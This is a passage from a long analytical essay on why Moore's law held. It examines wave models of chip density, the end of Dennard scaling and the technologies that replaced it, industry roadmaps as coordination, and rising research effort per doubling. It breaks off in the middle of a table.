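The last ceiling needed a correction. Burg and Ausubel print its base-10 logarithm as 9.95, with a confidence interval of 6.9 to 7.0. A value of 9.95 would mean nearly 9 billion transistors per square millimetre, so they almost certainly meant 6.95. Two other ceilings also lie outside their intervals. The first ceiling in the two-curve model is 3.0, with an interval of 3.45 to 3.50, and wave E's is 5.83, with an interval of 5.7 to 5.8, though rounding could explain the discrepancy for wave E. These look like misprints rather than failures of the method, but they make the tables harder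 to rely on.

Burg and Ausubel describe the pattern as a gain of at least tenfold in about six years, followed by at least three years of negligible growth. They suggest a commercial reason for the pauses, which give companies time to earn back their research spending by selling established products.

### Are the waves really there?

The published curves don't match that summary very well. Wave C raised the ceiling only eightfold, and wave F took nine and a half years. The gap between one wave reaching 90% of its ceiling and the next reaching 10% exceeds three years only once, from 1984 to 1988. Adding the six curves together, as the formula requires, gives density growth of about 11% a year from 1982 to 1986. At the other four transitions between waves, density always grows by at least about 24% a year, which is not far below the 29% average since 1973.

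The procedure was also designed to find waves. A computer program searched for three data points with a slope above 0.35 a year, which is almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, followed by at least four years in which growth flattened out. It also favored flat stretches. Because the definition of a wave included a pause of several years, finding such pauses is weak evidence that growth usually comes in waves.

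Six logistic curves have 18 adjustable parameters, fitted here to at most 55 yearly data points. Burg and Ausubel answer that AICc penalises the extra parameters, and that estimating the timing of the waves directly from the data reduces the risk of overfitting. But the program used the same data to choose the number of waves and their rough dates, and AICc does not penalise that search. They also fitted the logarithm of density, so a 20% miss counts equally in any year. This is sensible for a quantity that grows so much, but it gives a few early Fairchild circuits as much weight as modern processors.

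Burg and Ausubel matched the technologies to the waves afterwards, and they say "perhaps" about some of them. From wave B onwards, each technology was in use while the previous wave was still rising. That could be the slow start of an S-curve, but this explanation doesn't fit the 80486. When Intel released it in 1989, wave E contributed only about 1% of the density on the fitted curves, so by date the 80486 belongs in wave D. It is also a product that combined several improvements rather than a single driver, and its on-chip cache raises the average density even if no transistor gets smaller.

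After the early years, the data come only from Intel, so a gap in its products can look like a limit of the technology. The longest pause between waves overlaps with a deep slump in the chip industry. Tuomi reports that prices collapsed in 1984 and 1985 after chip makers had built far too many factories, and that Intel cut a third of its workforce. Burg and Ausubel did not collect data from other manufacturers, which could show whether density stalled everywhere or only at Intel.

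They also left out an important rival, the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond used for costs. Its shocks accumulate, so it too would stay above or below a fitted straight line for long stretches. If density had the average growth seen since 1973 and yearly shocks as large as those Farmer and Lafond found for the cost of a transistor, about one four-year period in nine would be as slow as 1982 to 1986. There are ten such periods between 1973 and 2013, so we would expect about one by chance. This check is rough because the size of the shocks comes from a different measure, but it suggests that the clearest pause in the series can be explained without an S-curve.

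Burg and Ausubel then fitted another S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves and predicted one or possibly two more waves before density levels off. They call this a speculative leap. A logistic curve has three parameters, so six points constrain its ceiling very little.

The study's firmest result is that density grew unevenly and that its long-run pace changed. The unevenness is hard to see on a log plot running from the ceiling of wave A to that of wave F. Slow growth from 1982 to 1986 left density a factor of 1.8 below where average growth would have taken it, which is less than 5% of the plot's height. The change of pace has a far larger effect. Over forty years, doubling every 17 months would make chips more than 10,000 times denser than doubling every 33 months would.

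## What kept chips improving after smaller transistors stopped being faster?

For about thirty years, making a transistor smaller also made it faster and cut its power use, a rule known as Dennard scaling. The rule failed in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept growing, from 42 million in the Pentium 4 in 2000 to 58 billion in a 2021 chip, doubling every 2.0 years on average. Since the count did not slow down after one large driver stopped, this period is a good place to look for substitutes.

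### Dennard scaling, step by step

The standard transistor, the MOSFET, is a switch. A voltage on its gate, an electrode on a thin insulator, lets current flow through a channel of silicon underneath. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every length and voltage by the same factor κ (kappa) and multiply the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one.

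| Quantity | Worked out from | Multiplied by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | length × width | 1/κ² | half |
| Current I | same current per unit of width | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Capacitance C (charge stored per volt) | area ÷ insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Switching delay | VC/I | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | VI | 1/κ² | half |
| Power per unit of area | VI ÷ area | 1 | unchanged |

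The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical κ for one generation of chips. Each generation could therefore fit twice as many transistors in the same space and run them 40% faster without producing more heat. Dennard and colleagues checked the rule with κ = 5 by comparing transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. The two sets of measurements nearly coincided after the voltages and currents were rescaled fivefold.

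They also pointed out two things that do not scale. One is wire delay, because a thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross a shrunken wire as the original. The other is leakage, which turned out to matter sooner.

### Why voltage and clock speed levelled off

A transistor never switches off completely. Below the threshold voltage, at which it turns on, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature, not size. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs about 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold, so each 60-millivolt reduction in its threshold makes it leak about ten times as much when idle. The 2-volt thresholds of the early 1970s left plenty of room for such reductions, but by 2000 there was very little left.

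A transistor switches slowly unless its supply voltage is well above its threshold voltage. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that chip makers kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it by about 1 volt for every 100 nm reduction in feature size. The supply reached 1.3 volts at the 130 nm generation, where the decline almost stopped. Had it continued, the 22 nm chips of 2012 would have run on 0.22 volts, barely above the thresholds of about 0.18 volts that Horowitz and colleagues calculated for fast circuits. They add that designers let leakage rise on purpose, because lowering the threshold increases leakage but allows a lower supply voltage. Total power is smallest when leakage is about 30% of the power spent on switching.

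The National Research Council's formula for heat shows what a fixed voltage does to a chip:

Power per unit of area = N × C × f × V²

The heat a chip produces per unit of area is proportional to NCfV², where N is the number of logic gates (small groups of transistors) per unit of area, C is the capacitance each gate drives, f is the clock speed and V is the supply voltage. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of κ multiplies N by κ², C by 1/κ, f by κ and V² by 1/κ², so heat per unit of area stays constant. If V stays constant instead of falling, heat per unit of area rises by κ², which means it doubles every generation. If the clock speed also stays constant, heat per unit of area still rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation.

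Chips had no room to absorb this. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had already risen 30-fold, largely because designers had raised clock speeds faster than transistors were speeding up. Rieger (2019), in *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography*, puts the peak at about 100 watts per square centimetre, at the 65 nm generation. That is more than the filament of a household light bulb, which gives off about 70 watts per square centimetre.

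Clock speeds had grown 1.8-fold every two years in the late 1990s. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004, and Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. At the old pace, clocks would have passed 1,000 GHz by 2024, when the fastest desktop processors reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts. (The chip designer Rambus describes a consensus that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007. Voltage stalled a few years before that, but it took time for the heat to become unmanageable.)

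### Strained silicon, thicker insulators and fins

The first substitute made up for gates that had stopped getting shorter as fast as before, since a shorter gate lets more current through. Strained silicon achieves the same by stretching or squeezing the crystal, which lets charge move through it more easily. Intel brought it into production with its 90 nm generation in 2003 and reported 10% more current in one of the two types of transistor on a chip and 25% more in the other. (The name of a generation once roughly matched the length of a gate. Rieger warns that the names have become unreliable, and today's "2 nm" is a label rather than a measurement.)

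By then the insulator under the gate was only 1.2 nm thick, about five atoms, and electrons were tunnelling through it. This leakage grows exponentially as the insulator gets thinner. A "high-k" insulator based on hafnium can be thicker and still give the gate the same control over the channel. Intel introduced it in 2007 together with metal gates, and reported that leakage through the gate fell more than tenfold.

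The fin-shaped transistor, or finFET, addressed the leakage that had stopped voltage from falling, which neither earlier change had done much about. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above. A finFET stands the channel on edge so that the gate covers three sides. The transistor then switches off more sharply and can run at a lower voltage for the same leakage. Intel started selling chips with fins in 2012 and claimed they were up to 37% faster at low voltage than their flat predecessors. Fins also save space, because the width of the channel runs upwards.

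Even so, the finFET replaced only a small part of what Dennard scaling had provided. Rieger estimates that falling voltages cut the energy of a switching operation by a factor of 2.25 every two years in the late 1990s, but by only 1.11 between 2010 and 2017. The gain in density was larger. Fins, strained silicon and tighter layouts together let chips hold nearly three times as many transistors as finer patterns alone would have.

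### Printing lines finer than the light allows

Chip makers print patterns by shining light through a mask. The closest spacing of lines, measured from the start of one to the start of the next, is

smallest pitch = 0.5 × λ/NA

where λ (lambda) is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The best machines with ordinary lenses use a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which gives a pitch of 71 nm. Rieger has their progress stalling in 2012.

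Multiple patterning gets around the limit by printing one layer in several passes. Engineers can split the pattern between masks with wider spacing and interleave the results. Or they can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line itself, which leaves two lines in its place. Repeating the process gives four. Together with other optical tricks, multiple patterning kept the pitch shrinking by about 20% every two years. But the extra steps are expensive. In data from Intel, the cost of a square millimetre of chip rose by about 15% per generation after 130 nm and by 30 to 35% after 22 nm. Rieger thinks multiple patterning is the likely reason for the faster increase.

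The industry originally forecast extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for the 65 nm generation, which Intel began making in 2005, but volume production with EUV started only in 2019. Chipmakers relied on multiple patterning in the years between. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which lenses absorb, so the machines use mirrors instead. With a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33, their smallest pitch is 20 nm. Although this driver came late, it improved resolution enough in a single jump to bring the machines roughly back to the long-term trend.

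The next version, High NA EUV, raises the NA to 0.55 and reduces the smallest pitch to 12 nm. ASML, the Dutch firm that builds the machines, finished installing the first one at Intel in 2024. In July 2026 it announced that Intel was using High NA EUV for some layers of laptop processors on sale to the public (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, puts the price of a machine at $380 million and reports that these layers match the yield of ordinary EUV, which needs several steps for the same job. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the Taiwanese contract chipmaker is waiting until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough.

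### Wrapped gates and power from the back

As gates got shorter still, even fins began to leak too much. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wraps the gate around all four sides of each sheet. Samsung started producing these transistors in 2022. TSMC followed with its 2 nm process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025, and Intel launched the first chips made on its 18A process in early 2026. TSMC aimed for N2 to run 10 to 15% faster than its 3 nm process or use 25 to 30% less power, and to fit at least 15% more transistors in the same area.

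Delivering power from the back of the wafer eases the wiring problem that Dennard and colleagues had worried about. Power lines and signal lines normally share the layers above the transistors, where thin wires waste part of the voltage. Moving the power lines to the other side leaves more room for signals and allows thicker power lines. Intel's 18A process already does this, as LaPedus describes in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. TSMC will do the same in its A16 process, for which it promises 8 to 10% more speed, 15 to 20% less power and up to 10% more density than an improved version of N2.

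In late 2026 the newest processes were still a small part of the business. N2 brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, while the 3 nm process, which still uses fins, brought in 33% (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Intel's yield on 18A, the share of chips that work, had reached 70% by November (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). A16 was not yet generating revenue in November (Sean, 2026, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*), though it was due to enter production before the end of the year. TSMC and Intel both plan volume production of their next full generation for 2028.

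### More than one die

A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, which limits the size of a die, a single piece of silicon. Chip makers now get around this limit by joining several dies in one package, side by side or stacked, with connections dense enough for them to work almost as one. Xilinx sold a programmable logic chip made of four dies in 2011. Stacking also saves energy because data travels a shorter distance.

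Nvidia's B200, an AI processor from 2024, has two dies with 104 billion transistors each. The trend since 1971 would have put a leading chip at about 162 billion that year, so one die is well below the line and two together are above it. We can split the growth since the Pentium 4 into its drivers, as Moore did in 1975. The transistor count doubled 12.3 times in 24 years. Growth in silicon area, from 217 to about 1,600 square millimetres, accounts for 2.9 of those doublings, and density accounts for the other 9.4. Density therefore doubled only every 2.6 years, while the count doubled every 2.0 years.

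This is input substitution, but the new input, a second die, costs about as much as the first, whereas shrinking a transistor usually made it cheaper. The B200's buyers run data centres and will pay far more for a processor than the Pentium 4's buyers would.

Packages still have room to grow. TSMC makes packages five times the size of a single exposure and is developing ones nine and fourteen times that size. Intel aims to fit a trillion transistors in one package, according to its *Press Kit* on Moore's law. Cerebras passed that number with a chip of 1.2 trillion transistors, made by leaving a whole wafer in one piece, though eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* rightly counts this as a larger die rather than a denser one.

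### From clock speed to cores to specialised chips

From about 2005, extra transistors had to provide the performance gains that had come from faster clocks. Intel and AMD both began selling desktop processors with two cores that year. Two cores running at half the speed of one do the same amount of work together, and they use the same power if the voltage doesn't change. But slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. Power depends on the square of the voltage, so a 20% drop in voltage cuts power by 36%, though the two cores take up twice the area of one.

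Making a single core more complex increases its performance by less than its area. Rieger attributes to Fred Pollack of Intel the rule of thumb that performance grows with the square root of area, so doubling a core's area makes it about 40% faster. Two cores can do up to twice as much work as one, but only if the work can be split between them. Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding more cores, because the part of the work that can't be split takes just as long.

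Heat remained a problem. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chip would eventually have melted. That is true if every transistor keeps switching at full speed. Designers avoided overheating by slowing down or switching off the parts of a chip not needed at a given moment, a practice known as dark silicon. Power density has stayed mostly below its mid-2000s peak even though transistor density has kept rising.

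If much of a chip has to be switched off at any time, it makes sense to fill the chip with circuits that each do one job well. Rieger estimates that such circuits can do 10 to 100 times as much work per watt as a general-purpose core. The best-known example is the graphics processor, which has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. It turned out to suit AI, and simpler number formats and matrix units later added to its advantage.

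Nothing replaced smaller transistors as a way to raise clock speed, but other methods kept increasing calculations per second. At each step, though, the gains have applied to a narrower range of work, from any program to programs that run in parallel, and then to a few kinds of calculation.

### Which trends held?

The table uses Rieger's estimates to compare the height of Dennard scaling with the 2010s. Its first row comes from the transistor counts above, and its recent figures for clock speed and single-core performance combine several of Rieger's numbers.

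| Measure | Growth every two years, before | Growth every two years, after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | 2.0× (1971–2000) | 2.0× (2000–2021) | Kept its slope |
| Density of logic transistors | 2.6× (1995–2000) | 1.9× (2010–2017) | Slowed |
| Transistors per dollar | 2.3× (1995–2000) | 1.4× (2010–2017) | Slowed |
| Switching operations per unit of energy | 3.6× (1995–2000) | 1.4× (2010–2017) | Slowed |
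| Performance of a single core | 2.3× (late 1990s) | 1.3× (2010–2017) | Slowed |
| Clock speed | 1.8× (late 1990s) | 0.9× (2010–2017) | Stopped |

The trend line is straightest for the measure that is easiest to keep improving by adding silicon. The lines for cost and energy bend clearly.

However, the late 1990s were an unusually fast period to use as a baseline. Before the 1990s, density doubled only about every three years, more slowly than in the 2010s. Rieger multiplies performance, power savings and cost savings into one measure of value, which grew 2.9-fold every two years in the early period, 7- to 10-fold in the late 1990s and 2.4- to 4.7-fold in the 2010s. The last range is probably too high, because it includes gains from faster switching that no longer showed up in clock speeds. Without those gains, it would be 1.9- to 3.8-fold.

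Density growth looks slower in more recent data. Burg and Ausubel thought that density had grown linearly rather than exponentially over the decade to 2021, although they had only estimates for the years after 2014. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in 2022. If its N2 and A16 processes both meet their targets, density will have risen by a little under 30% in the four years since, whereas doubling every two years would have quadrupled it.

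### Were the substitutes ready in time?

Researchers described a transistor similar to the finFET in 1989 and the finFET itself in a laboratory paper in 2000. Intel had it in production in 2012, 23 years after the first description and 12 years after the second. The industry had needed it since around 2001, when voltage stopped falling, and so went without it for about a decade. EUV took longer to reach production. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first images with EUV light in 1986. Volume production came 33 years later, in 2019, about 14 years later than the industry had forecast.

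Both inventions existed in the laboratory before chip makers needed them, but neither was ready for the factory on time, so less ambitious substitutes filled the gaps. Strained silicon and high-k gates kept transistors improving until fins arrived, and multiple patterning kept lithography improving at a rising cost. Other candidates never arrived. The industry gave up on printing with 157 nm light, and it never made the next move to larger wafers, although such moves had held down costs in earlier decades.

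Chip makers also have some control over when a substitute arrives. TSMC first planned to deliver power from the back of the chip in the improved version of N2, then moved that change to A16, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–TSMC's N2 Production Launch*, sees TSMC as managing risk in N2 by making only one big change, to the gate. Technical trouble may also have contributed to the delay. But when a company holds one improvement back until the previous one works, it spaces its improvements out, and regular spacing produces a much straighter trend line than breakthroughs that arrive at random.

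## Did Moore's law hold because the industry planned for it?

TSMC spaces out its own improvements, but for more than twenty years the chip industry worked from a shared timetable. Engineers wrote down, up to fifteen years ahead, what each new generation of chips would need and when. The timetable probably helped suppliers be ready at the same time, but the evidence that it kept transistor counts on one particular trend line is much weaker.

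### How can a forecast change what it predicts?

A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, masks, light-sensitive coatings and measuring tools, mostly from different firms. Production can't start until all of these are ready, so a supplier that finishes early has to wait and one that finishes late delays the others. Each supplier therefore does best by aiming for the same date as the rest, even if that date began as a guess.

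Suppose a generation needs ten new parts, whose development times are independent and average three years with a standard deviation of one year. The last part is ready after 4.5 years on average, with a standard deviation of seven months. Now suppose the firms agree on a date and move money to whichever part is falling behind, which cuts the standard deviation for each part to three months. The average wait for the last part drops to 3.4 years, and its standard deviation to less than two months. Coordination therefore makes progress faster and steadier even if the firms get no better at inventing.

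Software firms also have to guess how powerful computers will be when their products go on sale. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, cites a count of the lines of code in Microsoft's products. Its Basic programming language grew from 4,000 lines in 1975 to about half a million twenty years later, and Word from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about 2 million. Larger programs gave people a reason to buy faster chips, which paid for the next generation. (Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who did the count, concluded that software had grown faster than Moore's law. The figures actually imply doubling times of about 2.9 years for Basic and 2.1 for Word.)

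Chip makers that miss the planned date for a new generation lose out to competitors. Memory chips get much cheaper to make as volume rises, so the first firms to sell a new generation can cut prices before the others have started selling theirs. Mollick argues that this hurt firms that tried to jump ahead as well as firms that were slow, because ambitious new techniques often delayed their chips.

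### The roadmaps

In the early 1990s, US chip makers feared that Japanese competition would destroy their industry. Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, credits Gordon Moore, then chairman of Intel, with the idea of responding with a roadmap, a joint plan of the technologies the industry would need. The roadmap covered fifteen years, while a typical product lasted three.

About 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas in November 1992 to settle the industry's plan. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives an insider account of the process. The organisers started with a table of targets that continued past trends, such as the smallest feature size, the bits on a memory chip and the area of a processor. Eleven working groups then worked out what their fields, such as lithography or packaging, had to deliver. Their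 budget required the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon to fall from $4.00 in 1992 to $3.50 by 2007, and lithography could use 35% of the money.

The exercise did redirect some research. Participants found that the industry was investing too little in fields such as design, testing and packaging compared with factory technology. SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chip makers, started new work in those fields in 1993.

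Almost 300 people took part in the next roadmap, in 1994. Its organisers assumed that chips would keep quadrupling in complexity every three years until 2010, a doubling every 18 months. Many experts thought this was too fast. But according to Spencer and Seidel, the participants could not agree on a specific slowdown, so the organisers kept the old pace. Hundreds of people with different interests can settle on an existing trend without negotiating, which may be much of why Moore's law was useful for planning.

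The 1997 edition of the US semiconductor roadmap was the last national one. Industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan sponsored its international successor. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, knows of no other global high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinate the timing of new manufacturing methods in such detail. Competition authorities might normally have objected to this coordination, but a US law from the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited immunity.

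The international roadmap colour-coded the targets in its tables by how close they were. A red cell meant that nobody knew how to meet the target in a factory, and engineers called a column of red cells the "red brick wall". In the succession account, the red cells were a public list of missing drivers, drawn up years before the old drivers ran out. The last edition came out in 2016, and the engineers' association IEEE replaced it with a broader roadmap for devices and systems.

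### Did the people involved think it worked?

In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy "in one respect", because companies know they must stay on the curve to compete and so put in the effort. He also thought it had helped Japanese firms, which knew what to aim for once they saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying years later that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

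Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2002, "We don't adhere to Moore's Law for the hell of it." He added that everyone at Intel expected to meet it and that the growing difficulty was no excuse (Laws, 2015, *Moore's Law@50*). Carver Mead, the Caltech scientist who named the law, thought Moore's observation had given engineers permission to believe that progress would continue. *Moore's law* (Schaller, 1997) likewise describes the law as setting the pace of innovation and the rules of competition.

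All three men had worked closely with the technology, but Moore and Barrett also ran a company that gained when others believed in the law. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed the law partly as a tool to sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could not stay on the curve unless other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and close colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry and then set up the roadmaps. This is a reason to discount Intel's public statements, but it also supports the idea that the forecast influenced investment, because Intel would otherwise have had little reason to promote it to suppliers.

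Moore's law probably didn't influence the industry's planning from the start. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the 1975 forecast. Mollick finds that people in the industry didn't closely identify the industry's pace with Moore's law until the mid-1980s.

### Why planning is not enough

Chips had been growing more complex for over thirty years before the 1992 workshop, so planning on that scale can help explain why the trend continued but not how it began.

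The industry also missed its planned dates, often because it moved early. The 1994 roadmap scheduled 250 nm features for 1998, 100 nm for 2007 and 70 nm for 2010. The 250 nm generation arrived a year early. Intel was producing its 90 nm generation in 2003 and its 65 nm generation in 2005, roughly four and five years ahead of the plan, though these names only loosely matched feature sizes.

Chips, by contrast, stayed smaller than planned. The 1992 roadmap projected that processors would grow from 250 square millimetres to 800 by 2001, but the Pentium 4 of 2000 measured only 217. More of the growth in transistor counts therefore came from finer features, and less from larger chips, than the planners had expected. Input substitution explains this more easily than the idea that firms were carrying out a plan.

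However, the faster pace was also partly planned. Flamm reports that after a reorganisation in 1992, SEMATECH set out to shorten the interval between generations from three years to two. When the 250 nm generation arrived early, the 1997 roadmap adopted two-year steps instead of returning to three. People in the industry repeatedly called for a slower schedule to improve profits, but no firm wanted to slow down when its rivals might not. Moore described the same pressure in the Scientific American interview, saying that each company tries to get ahead of the curve. A target that firms try to beat sets a minimum pace, so it can prevent a slowdown without keeping growth constant.

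The shared schedule also could not stop progress from slowing when the technology became too difficult. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, and EUV lithography was about 14 years late. Intel brought out a new generation about every two years in the 2000s, but its move from 22 nm to 14 nm, completed in late 2014, took about two and a half years. Its 10 nm chips did not ship in volume until 2019, almost five years later. Intel was probably the company most committed to Moore's law. Its delays began before the final roadmap appeared, so the end of the roadmap cannot have caused them.

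Tuomi goes further and denies that Moore's law drove the industry at all. Tuomi attributes the rapid improvement in chips to unusual economic conditions, in which the supply of technology determined development and users' needs mattered little. Much of the argument rests on how badly the data fit the law. But firms can work towards a target and still miss it, so a poor fit does not show that the target had no effect.

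### Do shortfalls correct themselves?

If firms are steering towards a fixed line, they should make up for a shortfall. If the trend is just the sum of independent successes, the shortfall should persist. We can write both cases as

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)dₜ + sₜ₊₁

Here d is the gap, measured in doublings, between the actual count and the target line, s is a random yearly shock, and c is the share of the gap that firms close each year. If c = 0, shocks accumulate as a random walk. If c = 0.5, a shortfall of one doubling shrinks to a quarter of a doubling in two years.

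The difference becomes large over time. Suppose the yearly shocks are about 0.35 doublings, the size Farmer and Lafond estimated for the cost of a transistor. After fifty years, the typical gap is 2.4 doublings if nobody corrects anything, but only 0.4 doublings if firms close half the gap each year.

Nobody appears to have published a formal test of this kind on chip data. Mollick quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that hardly any research had examined what determined the Moore's law pattern. Several episodes still give some indication of the answer.

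From 1965 to 1968, no chip came close to Moore's line. Moore left those years empty on his 1975 graph, which makes the trend look more regular than it was. By the early 1970s, new chips were near the line again. Mollick's explanation is that manufacturing had advanced faster than designers could use it, until memory chips, with their simple repeating layout, let designers catch up. Because chips returned to the line before anyone was planning around the law, such a return is not proof of planning.

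After 1975, chip complexity fell short of Moore's forecast. He had expected the yearly doubling to slow gradually over about five years, partly because a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, would use up the last gains from clever design. That memory failed commercially, and the slowdown came almost at once. If the pace had instead fallen evenly over five years from one doubling a year to one every two years, chips would have ended up about 2.4 times as complex as they were. The industry never made up the difference. Growth continued from the lower level at about the pace Moore had forecast, and people came to regard this lower line as Moore's law.

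The clearest case of some firms making up for others' delays was the 64-kilobit generation of memory chips. Most US firms tried to include techniques intended for the generation after it, and ran into problems. Japanese firms enlarged their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier, so the new generation arrived when people expected it. Mollick thinks the whole generation would have slipped without the Japanese firms. Planning contributed, because the Japanese government had paid 40% of the cost of a joint research programme for five companies. But the chips' arrival on time also depended on rivals taking different technical routes. If every firm had followed the same plan, they might all have been late.

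Intel's processors allow a rough check for the roadmap years. The Pentium II of 1997 had about 40% of the transistors predicted by the two-year doubling trend, and the Pentium 4 had 79% three years later. The count doubled 2.5 times in those three years, instead of the 1.5 times the trend predicts. If the yearly shocks were independent and as large as those assumed above, growth that fast would happen by chance in about one three-year period in twenty. But these two chips stand out only in hindsight, and some of the growth came from on-chip cache.

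The long-run transistor count also fits slightly better with a model in which departures from the trend are later corrected. In 2021 the count was only 0.4 doublings below the two-year line drawn from the 1971 chip. If shocks were never corrected, it would end up that close about one time in eight, even if the expected pace were exactly one doubling every two years. This is mild evidence, especially since companies can raise the count by using more silicon.

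Planners also adjusted their targets to match actual progress. When the 250 nm generation came early, they kept the gain and drew the next roadmap from the new position. If planners always start from wherever the technology stands, the effects of shocks persist even though everyone is following a plan. Planning can then steady progress by keeping each shock small, without returning the count to an old path. Testing only for corrected shortfalls would miss this effect.

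### Does AI have an equivalent?

Developers can't have used the trend line in METR's graph of AI time horizons as a target for most of its length, because the first six years or so of the line predate the measure. They could do so now, because the graph is public.

A time horizon is also harder to plan for than a feature size. Engineers could turn "250 nm by 1998" into requirements for lenses, masks and coatings, but it is unclear how to turn "a ten-hour horizon by next year" into requirements for chips, data and training methods. AI developers share a hardware timetable to some extent, because chip makers announce new processes years ahead. This may steady the supply of computing power, but it doesn't determine how much developers buy or how well they use it. There is no public evidence that AI developers set budgets or release dates to stay on METR's line.

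The correction test cannot help much yet because METR's estimate for a single model can be off by a doubling. If a model appears to fall that far behind the trend and its successor appears to catch up, both the lag and the recovery could be measurement error.

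## Does a steady trend hide a growing effort?

Planning can keep research on schedule, but the research behind Moore's law has become more expensive. A trend could stay straight without any succession of S-curves if the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset a decline in how much progress each one makes.

### Progress per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

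growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They define research productivity as growth divided by effort, so the equation is true by definition and explains nothing by itself. But growth and effort can both be measured, and their ratio shows how much growth each unit of effort produces. If effort doubles and the growth rate stays the same, research productivity has halved.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures effort by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, so it includes spending on laboratories and equipment as well as people. By this measure, doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as much research as it did in the early 1970s. Effort therefore grew by about 7% a year, and each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before.

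The figure of 18 is fairly uncertain. An early draft of the same paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) put the rise at more than 75-fold. The blog Nintil points out that Intel's spending drives the steepest estimates, and suggests that some firms may have become worse at research. Even if they did, the trend needed a growing effort to stay straight. The figure is also based on a constant pace for Moore's law. If that pace slowed, research productivity fell by even more.

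One objection to comparing percentage growth in transistors with the absolute number of researchers is that researchers in 2014 added vastly more transistors to a chip than their predecessors did in 1971. Michael Webb, a co-author of the study, answered this objection, as Scott Alexander reports on the blog Slate Star Codex. A new material that lets engineers fit 5% more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip had a hundred before or a million. Discoveries of this kind add to the growth rate, so a constant number of equally good discoveries each year should give constant percentage growth.

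Crops show a similar pattern. Research on corn and soybeans grew between 6- and 24-fold, depending on the measure. Soybean yields kept growing at about 1% a year, while growth in corn yields, at around 3%, seems to have declined. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose about ninefold since 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year did not quite double. They also found that the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

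### How growing effort can produce steady growth

Charles Jones, one of the study's authors, had already used a formula for how research turns into progress. In slightly different notation, the formula in Jones (2002), *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of technology, such as the density of chips, and E is research effort. (The units are chosen so that the formula needs no constant.) The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if λ is smaller, some of them find the same things. β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Forecasters also apply this equation to AI. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

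growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If effort stays constant, A^β keeps rising and growth slows down. For growth to be constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Many earlier theories of growth in effect set β to zero, so a constant effort would be enough to keep growth constant. They also implied that growth would speed up as countries hire more researchers, which has not happened.

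The table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.2, which roughly fit the chip data. With these values, effort that grows at 7% a year gives growth of 35% a year. Both rates are continuous, and 35% corresponds to a doubling about every two years. The last two columns show what happens if effort never grows.

| Year | Effort | Technology level | Level with constant effort | Doubling time with constant effort (years) |
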